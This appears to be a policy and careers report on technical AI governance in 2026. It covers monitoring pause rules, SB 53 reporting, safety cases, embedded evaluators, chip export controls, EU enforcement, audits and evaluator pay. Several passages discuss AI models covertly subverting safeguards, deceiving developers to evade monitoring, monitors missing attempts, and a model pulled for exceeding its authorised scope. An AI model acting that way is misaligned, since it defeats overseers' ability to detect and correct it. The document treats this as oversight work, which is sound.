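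The main choice in a pause policy is what to do when nobody is sure whether a pause is needed. Under OpenAI's August rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September OpenAI proposed that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The automatic pause is safer because it works even if the person on call doesn't respond.

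A sensitive trigger can produce too many alerts. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month, ten of which involve a real attempt to break the rules, and its monitor flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions. Staff will get about 100 false alarms and at most ten real ones each month, and may start dismissing them all. If they do, they may close alerts faster than anyone could read the transcripts. It also matters who can dismiss an alert. In a monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in July for long-running sessions, the user whose session is paused can decide that the alarm was false. That user knows the task best but also wants it finished.

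### Reporting duties and SB 53

A law can require AI developers to report only incidents that cause harm, or near misses as well. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mostly covers incidents that cause harm. The version signed in September 2025 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

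No one is publicly known to have been injured in the Hugging Face attack, so the developer's duty to report a similar event might depend on how lawyers read the clause on deception. A broader duty would produce many trivial reports, but it would also let the state notice a pattern before somebody gets hurt. A reporting rule is failing if officials keep learning about incidents from victims or journalists.

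SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state, by default every three months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document it published in May, applies its risk assessments to models it has released and "in some cases internally" to risks from models that circumvent oversight. A reviewer should ask which cases those are and who decides. The summaries go to the state and not to the public, so outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough they are.

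### Reviewing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries and look there for ways to improve its use in AI. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator does not have to anticipate every danger. It does need staff who can find weaknesses in the developer's argument.

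On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines saying that companies should write a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not later use of the model, and OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

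In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. But the reviewers named in the proposal all work for the company, so a veto requires someone willing to delay a colleague's project. The review is probably a formality if reviewers never reject a case or attach conditions, or if a case doesn't change after an incident contradicts it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes four claims that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI. The following invented example about a coding agent is structured around those claims. *Subversion* here means secretly working against the developer's safeguards.

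**Claim:** Employees can use the agent for software work for three months without an unacceptable risk of harm from subversion.

The argument is that training did not encourage subversion, the agent has not attempted it in tests or in use, and the monitors would detect an attempt in time for staff to stop it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Staff read 2,000 rewarded training episodes and found none | How did they choose the episodes, and would they have recognised a subtle case? |
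| Strong tests do not provoke it | None in 5,000 attempts by a red team | How often did the agent recognise that it was in a test? |
| It has not happened in use | None found in 20,000 logged sessions | Did anyone look apart from the monitors whose reliability is in question? |
| Monitors would detect it | They caught 190 of 200 planted cases | Who wrote the planted cases, and were they as subtle as a real attempt might be? |

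A reviewer can work out how much the 20,000 clean sessions prove. If the true rate of attempts is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is about e<sup>−pn</sup>. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the data are compatible with any rate up to about 3 in 20,000. If staff run 100,000 sessions a month, there could be as many as 45 attempts in three months.

The monitors caught 95% of the planted cases, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 91% to 97%. At the pessimistic end of both ranges, with 45 attempts and a 91% catch rate, they would miss about four. This is a cautious upper estimate, and the true number may well be zero. The estimate assumes that future sessions will resemble the logged ones.

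The reviewer can accept the case with conditions, such as a limit on how much the agent is used. If the company limited the agent to 10,000 sessions a month, the same calculation would give about 0.4 missed attempts. The reviewer could also bar the agent from the systems where a missed attempt would do the most damage, and require a new case if the monitors find a single real attempt.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

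In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Both companies have started to do so, on different terms.

METR's team started at Anthropic in October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard. Anthropic is paying for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

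OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs of subversion in training, tests and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, another independent evaluator, is spending six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to oversight.

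These terms fall short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

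Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, a written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the staff and the company.

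In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard of continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the same access for assessors as for employees who do similar work. Apollo's four-month assessment and Transluce's six-week one are not continuous, though OpenAI describes them as a first phase.

### Can outsiders verify the rules?

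METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring system supports both sides of this dispute. Each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had deep access to code, documents and staff, and they found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. This is good evidence that outsiders can find real faults. But OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has repaired the faults that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

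Some proposed rules would be even harder to check. OpenAI wants companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some kinds of improvement.

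Companies have their own reason to want verification. OpenAI complains that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Common standards will not reassure rivals much unless somebody checks that each company follows them.

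Rules about procedure are the easiest to verify. An evaluator with access to the logs can check whether the monitors covered every session, or how long staff took to answer an alert. But even with full access, an evaluator cannot yet establish that a model will never turn against its developer, which is what the public would most like to know.

That gap is why people worry about false assurance. A company can invite a respected evaluator to answer a narrow question, and people may assume the evaluator has approved everything else. Legislators may then see less need for a law. Defenders reply that the alternative for now is to rely on the company's word. They can also argue that internal rules sometimes have real effects. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its authorised scope.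 But Altman called this a normal product decision, so it does not prove that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers badly wanted.

The danger of false assurance depends a good deal on what evaluators can say about the limits of their evaluations. Apollo is allowed to publish the questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal. A government that wanted to rely on embedded evaluators could reasonably require at least these rights.

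## Writing and enforcing rules that depend on technical detail

Rules about AI often depend on a number, such as the speed of a chip or the amount of computation used to train a model. Whoever writes such a rule has to choose what to measure, set a threshold, predict how companies will adapt, arrange for someone to check compliance, and plan for revision. The US government, for example, has had to redo most of this work for its export controls on AI chips since 2022.

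### The first chip rule

The original rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military AI and surveillance, but the same chips also do civilian work, so it had to define them by their specifications. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions:

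> bits per operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800
>
> data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

The second condition matters because training a large model takes many chips, which constantly exchange data.

Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. According to Nvidia's data sheet, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 16 × 312 = 4,992, and it transfers data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which was just as fast at arithmetic but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could sell the A800 without a licence.

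A drafter can look for this kind of loophole by asking which condition a company could avoid with the least harm to its product. Slower arithmetic would have made the A100 worse at everything, while a slower connection mainly affected customers who linked many chips together. Combining the two conditions did have an advantage, since it spared fast chips that are poor at working together, such as those for gaming.

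The rule's technical notes closed some less obvious loopholes. Some chips can skip calculations that involve zeros, and their makers advertise about twice the speed for such work. Without a note excluding this faster mode, the A100 could have scored either 4,992 or 9,984. Under another note, officials use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. This makes checking easy, and a company that understated its chip's speed would deter customers.

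### The 2023 revision

In October 2023 BIS removed the data-transfer condition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this specification. BIS kept the figure of 4,800 but renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP). It also added performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

According to Export Compliance Daily, the new rule put a chip in the most restricted category if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. A second category covered somewhat weaker chips, and for some of those the exporter only had to notify the government.

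The density line was meant to stop manufacturers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. Suppose a company divided the A100's design into three chips, each with a third of the area and a TPP of 1,664. Each would be far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0, so the rule would cover it. Four chips with a TPP of 1,248 each would escape the rule, but the customer would have to connect four times as many chips.

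The table applies both rules to three Nvidia chips. The densities are calculations from Nvidia's specifications and the sizes of the chips.

| Chip | TPP | Data transfer (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Covered by 2022 rule? | Covered by 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

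Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the revision. Its TPP is only 1.3% below 2,400, the threshold for one part of the second category. But the H20 reads data from its memory faster than the much more powerful H100, and memory speed is often the bottleneck when a model generates text. TPP measures arithmetic speed, so it understated how useful the H20 was for running models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all, and that summer the government agreed to grant some licences.

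A chip that exceeds the limit needs a licence, and officials must still decide whether to grant it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. This opened the way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, whose TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia had stopped selling it there by December.

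### Renting a chip instead of buying one

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in a data centre abroad. BIS had long advised that such rental was not an export, because the data centre sends its customer no goods, software or technology. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and on 18 November WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described it as proposed.

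BIS acted without waiting for the Senate. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that already has the chips may also need authorisation if it starts renting them to such a company.

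A customer might split its order, renting 700 chips at each of three data centres to get 2,100 in total while staying below the threshold at each site. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked" data centres together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include sites that share resources or balance workloads. A customer could still run separate jobs at unconnected sites, but training one large model that way would be much harder.

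Suppliers might also avoid asking who the customer is, but the rule presumes that they know about the prohibited use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, may be harder to police. Enforcing it requires distinguishing a recommender from a language model without reading the customer's data, which is close to one of the open problems that Reuel and colleagues list.

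The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority to regulate remote access, and a company could cite this in court. Some of the drafting happened outside BIS, whose *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

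Congress may settle part of the question through another bill. Eastland reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence package, which still had to pass. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

### Counting the operations in training

A limit on computing capacity can also be compared with a limit on training. At 40% of their top speed, a plausible rate, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

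Legislators chose to count operations partly because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. For most language models, a rough formula is:

> training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion of them and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly four times the EU's figure. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and the cost of training keeps the number of companies covered fairly small. California's SB 53 uses a higher figure, 10<sup>26</sup>.

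But the count of training computation can miss dangerous models. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train would take about 10<sup>24</sup> two years later. A small model can learn from the answers of a large one, or specialise in a dangerous area of biology. The count leaves out computation used to run the model after training, and UK AISI found that using more of it can raise test scores considerably. The count can also cover a large model that is not very capable.

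The EU therefore doesn't treat the count as final. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as one that does, using other evidence such as test results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies that exceed its threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

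A capability threshold is closer to what the public is worried about than a computation threshold, but test results depend on how hard the testers tried, and a developer might benefit from a weak test. A count of operations doesn't depend on the testers' effort. It makes sense to use computation to decide which developers have to run tests, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need.

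### Enforcement in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

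Technical staff are particularly useful in writing the information requests. A company asked to "describe your cyber evaluations" could reply with generalities. A better request would ask, for each evaluation of the released version, how many attempts the model had, how many tokens it could use, how often it refused and which safeguards were off. The request has to state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. Someone then has to check the reply for problems, such as the company having tested a different version from the one it released.

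The AI Office reported in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff. But they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and general-purpose models were only part of their work. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so it is too early to judge how well it uses them.

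Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it promise to write a safety framework, assess each model before release, send the AI Office a report on it and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

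The code is meant to serve until formal technical standards are ready. European standards bodies write these in committees, where members comment on successive drafts until they broadly agree. The work resembles writing the technical notes in the chip rule. The Act requires "state of the art" evaluations, and a standard could specify the minimum number of attempts, how to treat refusals, and what to do if the model cheats. A researcher who has run such tests will know which of these details change the result. The process is slow, and the standards for high-risk AI systems missed their original 2025 deadline.

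### What an auditor would examine

Two American states rely partly on auditors. Illinois's SB 315 contains audit duties for AI developers, and California's approach includes a register of auditors.

The most practical audit question is whether a company kept the promises in its safety framework. If a framework promises that monitors will cover every internal session in which a model uses tools, an auditor could take the company's computing bills, which its safety team does not control, and check whether the monitoring logs account for all the billed activity. The auditor could also pick 200 sessions at random and look for each one in the logs. If all 200 were there, the share of unmonitored sessions would probably be below 1.5%.

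An auditor should also check that the released model is the one that was tested, that the people who approved the release saw the unfavourable results, and that the company reported the incidents it was supposed to report. Most of these checks require access to internal records and staff. An auditor who sees only the documents a company has selected can check whether they are consistent, but not whether any are missing.

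Few people have all the necessary skills. Financial auditors know how to draw samples and trace evidence, but few can tell whether a tester tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous ability. Machine-learning researchers can judge the test but may never have had to prove that a record is complete. Audits of chip rules need a different combination of skills, because auditors have to trace who ultimately owns a customer and work out whether its data centres are linked. A register can help companies find auditors, but it does not create these skills, and being listed is weak evidence of competence unless applicants have to demonstrate it.

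### Do technical rules age too quickly, or favour large firms?

The chip rules support the complaint about ageing. BIS had to drop one of the first rule's two conditions after a year, and a chip designed to fall just below the second rule's limits soon appeared. A former congressman makes a related objection in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US restrictions. He fears that new chip controls will help Chinese chipmakers in the same way, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

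The satellite case shows that customers and competitors can also adapt to a rule, not only the companies it covers. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because China wanted its own chip industry long before these controls, and Huawei might have grown without them.

Vaguer wording would go out of date more slowly, but companies wouldn't know what was legal until an official told them. A compromise is to set a clear number and also let officials impose requirements case by case. The November rule does this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It sets a 12 million threshold for suppliers who know where their chips are going, and BIS can also require a licence by informing a supplier that particular items present an unacceptable risk of ending up in a data centre that exceeds the threshold. Legislators can also let an agency update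 the number, as the EU has done, so that changing it doesn't require a new law.

Claims that a requirement is impossible deserve some scepticism too. The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills in the defence package, would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventories. The semiconductor industry's association called such mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible. But Eastland reports that Nvidia has announced it will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track where chips are. The software may still not stop a determined smuggler.

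Compliance costs tend to favour large firms. A $2 million audit is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it takes 4% of the revenue of a company with $50 million. Compute and revenue thresholds reduce much of this problem because they exempt most small developers. They help a small company less if it trains a very large model, but arguably they shouldn't help it more, because the company's size doesn't make a dangerous model any safer.

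Approved lists can be a greater obstacle than cost. Under the November rule, manufacturers may need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorised". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers headquartered in countries such as Israel, who cannot qualify as authorised, face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A young company is less likely to have that approval, even if its chip is good and its customers are honest.

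## Comparing employers: access, independence, pay and job security

A researcher moving into technical AI governance can choose among six broad settings, which differ in what staff see, what they can say about it and how much they can decide. The table compares the settings as of December 2026.

| Setting | What staff can see | What they can publish | What they can decide | Who pays | How long posts last |
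|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute (UK AISI, CAISI) | Unreleased models that developers share voluntarily, and sometimes classified intelligence | Some research at UK AISI; very little at CAISI since mid-2026 | What to test and what to advise | Taxpayers | Up to four years at CAISI; varies at UK AISI |
| Regulator (EU AI Office, BIS) | Whatever the law lets them demand | Rules, guidance and decisions, without company secrets | Requirements, licences and fines | Taxpayers | Permanent for many civil servants; often fixed-term for AI Office specialists |
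| Third-party evaluator (METR, Apollo Research) | Whatever a developer agrees to show | Reports, usually after the developer has checked for secrets | What to test and conclude | Donors, governments or clients | As long as the money lasts |
| Safety or preparedness team in an AI company | Models in training, internal data and incidents | What the company approves | What to recommend to the company's leaders | The developer, often partly in shares | Open-ended, but the company can dismiss staff |
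| Think tank | Mostly public information | Almost anything, after internal review | What to propose | Donors, governments or clients | Often the length of a grant |
| Legislative or ministerial office | Draft laws and confidential briefings, rarely models | Little under their own names | What to advise | Taxpayers | Often as long as the politician stays |

### Access and influence

Staff with more access to a model usually have less freedom to discuss it publicly. A preparedness researcher at an AI company can follow a model throughout its training, but the company decides what the public learns. Someone at a think tank can criticise the same model freely, but has to work from whatever the company published.

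METR has an unusual mixture of access and independence. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside a company. An employee of one company could not have compared all four in this way. In exchange, the companies had a right of approval over the non-public evidence.

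Not everyone at METR sees its confidential material. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which cover information about models, funding and relationships with AI companies. A new employee might not know that a colleague is testing an unreleased model.

UK AISI offers its researchers pre-release access to several frontier models and opportunities to publish, according to AISI's *Careers*. CAISI also relies on companies to volunteer their models, but some of its staff can see classified intelligence that a nonprofit probably can't. For one cyber post, NIST required a current top-secret clearance because the work needed immediate access to such intelligence. The holder would compare AI models' capabilities with real adversaries' methods and brief senior national security officials, but could publish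 few of the findings.

Regulators have legal powers that testing institutes lack, but regulators' technical staff probably spend more time checking companies' evidence than producing their own. 80,000 Hours warns that some governance jobs are less technical than they sound. Jobs in political offices are even less technical. An adviser there may get a clause changed with one good memo, but has to rely on other people's experiments.

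Preparedness staff are closest to release decisions but don't make them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a job on the risks of self-improving AI. The researcher would defend models against data poisoning (planting harmful training data), build tools to interpret AI reasoning and track how far AI was automating OpenAI's own engineering. OpenAI wanted someone "tasteful and strategic", which IBTimes UK interprets partly as able to raise a problem without causing panic or being sidelined. That is a reasonable guess about any job that involves reporting risks to an employer that wants to ship a product.

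### What the posts pay

CAISI's pay follows two NIST bands. According to a NIST notice, band IV requires a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering, and band V also requires experience of leading technical teams. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a research scientist post across both bands in December 2025, and NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) gives slightly higher pay figures for the following year. Another NIST notice (2026) puts the maximum for band IV at $187,093, and a band V team leader can earn at most about $10,000 more than that.

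METR pays much more. The figures below come from its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* and *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. METR is willing to pay exceptional researchers well above the range for the research post.

| Post | Date | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, research scientist (bands IV and V) | December 2025 | $120,579–195,200 |
| CAISI, frontier assessment (bands IV and V) | February 2026 | $121,785–197,200 |
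| UK AISI, most technical posts | 2026 | £65,000–145,000 (about $87,000–195,000) |
| METR, evaluation execution | 2026 | $286,000–503,000 |
| METR, research | March 2026 | $250,000–450,000 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | May 2026 | $295,000–445,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, research associate | August 2026 | £45,505–51,465 |
| Alan Turing Institute, senior research associate | August 2026 | £57,000–58,482 |

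Pay at the Alan Turing Institute (2026), a research institute and not strictly a think tank, gives some idea of what British policy research offers. The top UK AISI salary is about two and a half times as high. The EU AI Office uses the EU's general staff pay grades, so it has little room to match an AI company's offer.

UK AISI salaries consist of a base and an allowance, and only the base counts towards the employer's pension contribution. In a 2025 notice for a *Research Scientist*, the top package of £145,000 was made up of a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The institute contributes 28.97% of the base, which came to about £19,900 a year on those figures. The same percentage of the whole package would have been about £42,000. The base has risen since then.

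METR's salaries are an exception to 80,000 Hours' warning that governance work pays much less than industry. An older, undated notice from METR offered $158,000 to $276,000. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, and that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree. METR's *Careers* lists base pay "competitive with top AI labs" and a matching pension contribution of up to 8% of salary, but no equity, since a nonprofit has no shares.

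### Comparing salary, shares and location

Suppose a senior researcher could get the top of the advertised salary range at OpenAI, METR, CAISI or UK AISI. The first three all have offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, so living costs would be much the same. UK AISI is in London, and if living there cost 20% less, its top salary of $195,000 would buy as much as about $244,000 in San Francisco. Suppose also that OpenAI added shares worth $300,000 a year at their price on the day of the offer. The salaries are the advertised ones, but the 20% is invented, and so is the $300,000, because IBTimes UK gives no figure for equity.

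| Employer | Salary | Salary adjusted for location | Total with shares at full price | Total if shares lose 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $445,000 | $445,000 | $745,000 | $475,000 |
| METR | $503,000 | $503,000 | $503,000 | $503,000 |
| CAISI | $197,200 | $197,200 | $197,200 | $197,200 |
| UK AISI | $195,000 | $244,000 | $244,000 | $244,000 |

METR's salary is $58,000 higher than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's offer is worth more only if the shares it includes are worth more than that each year. They could easily be worth far more, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. But shares are riskier than salary. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and to make no profit before 2030.

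The government job would pay less than OpenAI whatever happened to the share price. Even if the OpenAI shares turned out to be worthless, this researcher would earn about $1 million less in salary before tax over four years at CAISI, or about $690,000 less at the bottom of the ranges. Taxes, healthcare and pensions would change these totals.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that letting AI companies police their own models weakens independent checks, according to an Associated Press report relayed by 24-ore in *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. But outside evaluators have ties to developers and to one another. Several share funders, they need developers' permission to see unreleased models, and their staff move among a small number of organisations.

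Some of these employers share funders or fund one another. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced philanthropic money for both METR and RAND, which evaluate AI systems for different dangers. METR also lists UK AISI as a donor and a partner, and earns a small part of its income advising the EU AI Office on how to assess loss of control. If METR, UK AISI and the AI Office all reached the same conclusion about a model, those would not be three fully independent opinions.

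These links don't show that anyone has changed a finding. Many of the donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, have no obvious interest in whether a particular AI model looks safe. It's more likely that funders prefer people who share their view of which risks matter, and that evaluators then neglect other risks. METR's list of donors gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on any one of them.

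The clearest safeguard is METR's refusal to take money from AI companies. Barnes once wrote that METR would accept donations from individual employees of these companies, excluding senior decision-makers, if these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. If it cannot remove a conflict, it promises to disclose it in the relevant report.

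Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also commits the organisation to a conflict-of-interest policy and recommends that AI evaluation model itself on larger, well-established industries. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because financial auditors have professional standards and legal duties but still depend on fees from the companies they audit. METR avoids that problem by relying on donors, who can stop giving for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

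An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money still depends on them for access. The companies give METR extensive free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes acknowledges that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". A company annoyed by a report could decline the next evaluation. Only a legal right of access would remove this pressure, and even then an evaluator might need the company's help to understand what it was looking at.

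Staff move between employers. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, took part in the Hugging Face investigation for Redwood Research, alongside two METR employees, and METR's website now lists him among its technical staff. Such moves are natural in a field with few experts, and they spread skills quickly. But a report by two organisations may then reflect the habits of one small group, whose members may hesitate to criticise somebody they could soon be working for. Reviewers from other fields, such as aviation safety or financial audit, would help with this more than another AI evaluator would.

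Government institutes don't depend on donors, but they answer to politicians. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, two former officials say that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. According to CNA, a White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department were the reason for a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

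OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI, a public tester, more money and support. It may sincerely want better testing, but a company that expects strict state laws might also prefer a friendly federal body that tests models only when developers agree.

### How long the jobs last

CAISI's appointments can run for up to four years without a new competition, but they may end sooner. The notice allows for a one-year trial period, after which NIST terminates the appointment unless it certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The criteria include performance, but also the needs of the agency and the efficiency of the federal service, which a researcher can do little about.

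The center is also small and politically exposed. It has had several directors in 2026, and its $10 million budget would cover the salaries of only about 50 people at the top of band V, with nothing left for benefits or computing. None of its six teams was hiring on 30 September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. A House bill, which Roll Call attributes to the Republican Jay Obernolte, would write the center into law. That would make it harder for a later administration to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it.

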